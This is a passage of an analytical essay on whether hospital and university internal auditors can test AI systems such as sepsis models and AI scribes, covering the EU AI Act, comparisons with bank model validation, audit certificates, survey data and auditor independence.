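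The EU's AI Act formally requires more. Under Article 26, an organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Auditors could compare a hospital's results with that figure, although the Act doesn't require the hospital to repeat the measurement on its own patients.

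Hospitals in the EU do not have to do any of this yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, including education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Medical devices are such products, so the later date probably applies to most diagnostic and prediction software. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

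### Objections to the comparison with banks

Banks validate their models partly because examiners ask about them. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that US regulators now ask detailed questions about AI governance, vendors and shutdown switches in every routine examination. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own AI questions and risk tiers in September. No official routinely asks hospitals for validation reports on their sepsis models.

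The objection is sound, but the pressure on banks is easing in some ways. In August 2026 two of the three federal agencies finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* described the change as a move away from process and documentation. These standards and the non-binding guidance on models leave more to each bank's judgment. If banks keep validating as thoroughly as before, hospitals could plausibly do it without examiners too, but if banks cut back, the critics will have been right that examiners were the main reason they validated. It is too early to tell which will happen.

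Banks also have more money than hospitals. With their $30 billion threshold, the agencies already recognize that small banks can't be expected to do what very large ones do. But the reasoning behind the threshold applies poorly to hospitals, because a small bank's size limits how much money a faulty model can lose, while a missed case of sepsis is as dangerous in a hospital with 20 beds as in one with 1,000.

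The third objection is that banks can record whether a loan defaulted and how much they lost, while clinicians disagree even about which patients had sepsis. This is a serious difference for the scribe, because clinical notes, unlike accounts, have no totals that must balance. It is a smaller difference for prediction models, because sepsis shows up within days, while a default may take a year. Banks also never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid, but they validate their models anyway and document the limitation.

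Banks have a reason to care whether their models work, because a bad credit model costs them money, whereas most of the harm from a bad sepsis model falls on the patient. That fits with Nong's finding that hospitals may lack a financial incentive to test, and it suggests that good advice alone won't get hospitals to test their models as banks do.

Cost is the easier problem, because hospitals could share the work. The bank agencies accept validation by outside parties if the bank oversees them. A shared service would also have more cases to test on, which a small hospital cannot get by spending more. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year has about 70 sepsis cases, so if its model detected 65% of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 76%. Twenty such hospitals together have 1,400 cases, enough to narrow the margin to about 2.5 points either way. Hospitals in larger systems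 can already pool their staff and data, which may be one reason they test so much more than independent ones.

When results are pooled, an average over twenty hospitals can conceal one where the model fails, perhaps because that hospital treats many cancer patients. The service would have to group similar hospitals and give each hospital its own figures, even if they are imprecise. Each hospital would still have to check how its own staff respond to alerts, because the service could not. The vendor should not run the service, for the same reason that a bank's developers don't validate their own models. For AI scribes, the service could run every new version on the same set of recorded practice visits and send the results to all its members, so that 50 small hospitals would not each need a clinician to mark the same notes.

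## Whether audit teams have the skills and the independence

Many hospitals and universities have no equivalent of a bank's validation staff, so their internal auditors may be the only independent people who could test an AI system. The auditors may not know how to test one, or they may have helped write the rules they would be checking.

### What the standards ask of a team without the skills

Under the IIA's standards, internal auditors may take on only work for which they have, or can acquire, the necessary competence. The chief audit executive must ensure that the team as a whole has the skills for the services described in its charter, which sets out the unit's role. One auditor who understands prediction models can therefore be enough, and a team whose charter covers few services needs fewer skills.

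Suppose a hospital has three internal auditors, and none of them has ever calculated a model's sensitivity. If their plan includes the sepsis model, the chief audit executive can train one of them, hire someone, bring in a specialist, or rely on tests by another department. The team can also leave accuracy out of the audit, but then the chief audit executive has to tell the board how limited resources affect the team's coverage. If the plan leaves out an assurance engagement in a high-risk area, the chief audit executive must also tell the board why.

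An audit team can follow the standards fully and never test an AI system. A board that has heard nothing about a skills gap should ask, because the team could have the skills or nobody could have considered the question.

Relying on someone else's test also takes some skill. The chief audit executive must document the basis for relying on the work and remains responsible for the conclusion. The IIA suggests looking at the other party's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, qualifications, method and evidence. An auditor can check the first three without knowing any statistics, but checking the method requires some. If a data scientist reports a high AUC for the sepsis model, the auditor has to know to ask whether it includes scores calculated after doctors had acted, as Michigan's highest figure did.

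### Three skills and the certificates that cover them

People who say that auditors need "AI skills" may mean any of three things. The table applies them to the sepsis model.

| Skill | Typical question | What the auditor needs | Closest credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing governance | Did the AI committee approve the model before launch? | Interviewing, sampling and reading records | Certified Internal Auditor (CIA) |
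| Testing IT controls | Can someone change the alert threshold without approval? | Access rights, change logs and system settings | Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) |
| Judging performance | How many sepsis cases does the model miss? | Statistics, database queries and clinical advice | ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), in part |

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) awards the Certified Internal Auditor (CIA) qualification. A syllabus for the first part of the exam, on the website of Britain's Chartered IIA, covers objectivity, professional care, competence and quality. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, runs two other certificates, including Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), which covers the audit process, IT governance, system development, operations and security. A good CISA holder would discover that somebody had raised the sepsis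 alert threshold from 6 to 14 without permission, but the certificate doesn't show that its holder could work out which threshold is better for patients.

ISACA's AAIA certificate, launched in 2025, comes closest to the third skill because it covers how organisations develop, test and monitor AI systems. But its exam is multiple-choice, so a candidate can pass without ever having measured a real system's error rate. No audit certificate qualifies its holder to decide whether a patient had sepsis. UTHealth Houston's audit team, with its accounting and IT audit certificates, was well qualified for the governance audit it carried out.

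### What the surveys measured

The most relevant survey for hospitals is *Reimagining Healthcare Internal Audit* (2026), which the consulting firm Protiviti produced with the Association of Healthcare Internal Auditors. It asked audit leaders at hospitals and health insurers which AI-related engagements internal audit "has performed or plans to perform". Respondents could choose several answers.

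| Type of engagement | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| AI governance | 63% |
| AI policy compliance and responsible AI principles | 37% |
| AI model risk or validation | 22% |
| AI vendor or third-party risk | 20% |
| Whether AI delivers its expected value | 14% |
| None | 22% |

In its closing remarks, Protiviti describes the 63% as "already performing" AI governance engagements, but the survey question also counted planned engagements. The share that had finished one when surveyed could be much lower.

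The sample was small, since the percentages fit a total of about 51 people. The six answers on how far teams use AI themselves, for example, match 19, 13, 7, 7, 3 and 2 respondents. The 22% for validation would then be 11 people, and even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. Some of the 11 may also mean that they check whether somebody else validated the model, which is a governance audit. The safest reading is that most healthcare audit teams had neither tested an AI model's performance nor planned to.

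Protiviti also reports that 37% of respondents named skill gaps or limited AI experience as a hurdle to using AI tools in their own work. That figure doesn't measure how many teams are unable to audit AI. The tools that teams use are a better clue. Only 14% used Python or R, the programming languages that data scientists mostly use, while 57% used Excel. Teams budgeted 18% of their time for finance and 8% for quality, safety and patient care.

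Still, Protiviti describes two audits in which internal auditors checked AI-related output. In one, at a health system, the documentation captured by an AI scribe often did not fully support the diagnoses that clinicians had coded. In the other, software that assigns billing codes without a human had misread medical records and miscoded thousands of accounts. Protiviti names neither organisation and gives no error rates. The auditors could probably do this because hospitals have long checked human coders against written rules, so the criterion and the expertise already existed. The first audit compared the codes with the documentation, not with what the patient had said, so it would have missed, for example, an allergy that the scribe left out.

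No comparable survey appears to cover AI skills among university auditors. The closest is the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), which surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025. It asked them to divide their audit plans among 14 areas, which did not include AI. The 51 or so respondents in educational services, a broader group than universities, gave 12% of their plans to cybersecurity and 8% to other IT.

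That survey also shows that these teams have little room to add skills. In education, the average team had 7.7 people, and the share reporting a budget cut rose from 9% to 31% in a year. In health care, the average was 9.7 people, and a third reported budget cuts, up from 6%. Only about 30 respondents were in health care, so the health care figures are rough.

University auditors may also lack an AI policy to audit against. KPMG's *On the 2026 higher education audit committee agenda* (2026) cites a 2025 study of nearly 800 higher education professionals, in which fewer than 40% of institutions had formal policies on acceptable use of AI. KPMG advises audit committees to ask whether internal audit has the skills and resources for AI. A committee would learn more by asking which AI systems' error rates the team has measured or recalculated, and what it found.

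For the profession as a whole, *Focus on the Future* (Chambers, 2026) reports a survey of 213 people in audit roles in North America and Europe. Only 28% were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively, and 63% of organisations had not defined a risk appetite or governance framework for AI. Confidence is a weak measure of skill, though. The doctors in Biro's experiment trusted the AI drafts but missed most of the errors in them. The phrase "audit AI risks" could also refer to any of the three skills.

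A separate 28% figure concerns data analytics. AuditBoard's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025) found that 92% of audit heads named analytics as the most important technology skill for the future, but only 28% reported high or advanced use of it. Analytics is closer to what a performance test requires, but a team that is very good at finding duplicate invoices may still not know how to validate a model.

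Protiviti and KPMG sell audit services, and AuditBoard, now called Optro, sells audit software. AuditBoard also commissioned the survey that Chambers reports and drew the respondents from its own customer panel. All three publishers benefit from findings that auditors lack skills or that most of their peers already audit AI. The 28% could be biased in either direction, because people who already use specialist software may be better equipped than average. The surveys' findings are broadly consistent, but no board should use their percentages as a benchmark.

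### Auditing rules that the auditors helped to write

The University of California's chief compliance and audit officer, Alexander Bustamante, also co-chairs its AI Council, which the university set up in 2022 to help put its principles on responsible AI into practice. He and his team wrote the university's guidelines on AI applications. The university's *Risk Management Subcommittee* page lists the deputy audit officer, Matt Hicks, as co-chair of the group that designs its framework for AI risk, and the systemwide audit director as a member. These lists may be out of date, because the university has kept its current roster elsewhere since September 2024.

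Hicks also oversees the preparation of the yearly audit plan, which for 2026–27 includes 300 hours on AI governance at the Irvine campus. If Irvine's auditors concluded that the risk framework was weak, they would be criticising the work of a senior audit colleague who helps decide what they audit. They might do so anyway, and there is no evidence that these roles have softened any audit.

A subtler problem is self-review, in which people overlook the gaps in their own work. The subcommittee's description lists compliance, privacy, bias, security and ethics among the risks of AI, but not wrong output. The planned audit of the AI scribe at UCLA doesn't cover the accuracy of the notes either. This could be a coincidence, since audit plans elsewhere have the same gap. But auditors who helped write a list of risks are not the people most likely to notice what is missing from it.

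The IIA's standards don't forbid this kind of involvement. They set conditions that depend on the auditor's role.

- If an auditor was responsible for an activity in the previous 12 months, the IIA presumes that the auditor cannot audit it objectively.
- If the team has given advice on a subject, the chief audit executive must confirm that the advice doesn't impair objectivity, and must choose staff for the later audit accordingly.
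- If the chief audit executive is responsible for a function, an independent party outside internal audit must oversee any audit of it.
- If a role outside internal audit is permanent, the charter must describe it and its safeguards, and the board needs another source of assurance, such as an outside firm that reports to it directly.

It is hard to tell whether internal auditors who sit on an AI council are taking on responsibility or only giving advice. The IIA defines advisory work as stopping short of "taking on management responsibilities". Commenting on a draft policy is clearly advice, but the California subcommittee also interprets the university's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to accept), which looks more like a decision for managers. The cautious course would be to have someone from outside audit the council and its framework and report to the Regents, while campus auditors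 check how departments use AI.

The same conflict can arise without an AI council. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, 27% of the heads of audit in health care and 20% of those in education were also responsible for compliance. If the compliance office decides which AI tools need a full risk assessment, its head shouldn't also lead the audit of those decisions.

Even so, auditors have good reasons to get involved early. In *UK Internal Audit's Use of Innovative Tools to Provide Reasonable Assurance*, Reed and Anibaba, who lead internal audit at the University of Kentucky (UK), argue to its trustees that building oversight into the planning of AI governance leaves less to fix after deployment. They offer no figures, but the argument is plausible. For example, an auditor who reads a draft scribe contract can ask for monthly samples of recordings while the hospital can still negotiate.

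Kentucky's audit unit advises on AI governance across the university and is helping to develop guidance on acceptable use, an inventory and risk tiers. At the same time, it is assessing "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff adopt without approval, in the College of Medicine. The unit can reasonably check whether the college follows guidance that the unit helped to write, because that is a question of fact, but it is badly placed to judge whether the guidance is good.

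Auditors can keep most of the benefit of early involvement if they ask for criteria but let others choose them. On a hospital's AI committee, an auditor can insist that somebody set a maximum error rate for the AI scribe. If the auditor also proposes 1%, the hospital will later need someone else to judge whether 1% was sensible.

Small audit teams will struggle to keep advising on AI separate from auditing it. In Protiviti's survey, the largest group of healthcare organisations had revenue of $1 billion to $5 billion, and four in five of them had five or fewer audit staff. In a team that small, the person who understands AI well enough to advise on it is usually the only one who could audit it. Two neighbouring hospitals could solve this cheaply by auditing each other's AI governance, as long as both boards agreed and neither hospital had advised the other.

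### Ways to get the missing skills

PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit* sets out the usual choices for a chief audit executive, who can spend more on training, hire specialists if there is enough work to keep them busy, or buy in outside experts when needed. (PwC sells such outside expertise.) Training probably suits governance and IT controls best, since it builds on what auditors already do. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal Auditing Competency Framework* (2025) offers templates for finding skill gaps. There are four main options for performance testing, and the evidence on all of them is limited.

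| Remedy | Cost | Evidence that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring a specialist | A permanent salary, adding 10% to 13% to an average team | Banks employ such people, but as validators outside internal audit |
| Outside experts | A fee for each audit | Consultancies' own accounts, without error rates |
| A joint team with data scientists and clinicians | For one sepsis model, about three weeks of an analyst's time and 80 hours of clinicians' time | Several published validations of the sepsis model, none by an audit unit |
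| AI tools for auditors | Licences or fees based on use, plus time to check the results | Wide use, but few measurements of accuracy |

Fully checking eight treatment tools would take a specialist only about half a year, so the new hire would need other work, such as billing analytics. Hiring one could suit a large health system but is hard to justify for a university that wants to test one essay detector every two years.

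Audit teams often turn to outside experts, and 35% of the teams in Protiviti's survey already share audits of technology, cybersecurity or data with an outside firm. If the auditors ask a firm only for "an AI audit", they may well get another review of policies. They would do better to specify the system, the period, what counts as an error and the number of cases, and to ask for the error rate with its margin of error. The hospital should also find out whether the firm helped to choose or install the tool.

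The evidence is strongest for joint teams, because physicians and data scientists have already validated the sepsis model in Michigan, Houston, Boston and elsewhere. The time needed is also modest. Nearly half of healthcare organisations with $1 billion to $5 billion in revenue budget between 4,000 and 7,500 audit hours a year. A sepsis audit takes about 200 hours of the analyst's and clinicians' time, or 3% to 5% of that budget, not counting the auditors' own time. The data scientists must not have built or chosen the model. If they join the audit as temporary auditors, the 12-month rule is a sensible test for them too.

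Having skilled people available is not enough, though, because hiring does not widen an audit's scope. UTHealth Houston's medical school had researchers who could test the sepsis model, and the VA inspectors' team included a physician, but neither audit's scope covered accuracy.

AI tools are the cheapest remedy to start with. In Protiviti's survey, 94% of teams already used AI in some way, but mostly for office work such as summarising interview notes (59%); 27% used it to help test controls. Only 4% had formal standards and oversight for using it at scale. AI could shorten the sepsis audit by drafting the database queries, provided that someone who can read the queries checks them. Auditors have to be more careful when they let AI make judgements, because Fox and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction can determine how many errors an AI reviewer upholds.

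Kentucky's auditors plan to pilot their AI tools in one area, such as IT audit, and compare AI-assisted results with traditional audit work for accuracy, efficiency and consistent documentation. The pilot could also train auditors to measure a tool's performance. For example, a team could take 200 old transactions, 40 of which auditors had found to break a rule, ask the tool to find those 40, and count the misses and false alarms. The team could then calculate the tool's sensitivity and false positive rate, using data it understands and without involving patients.
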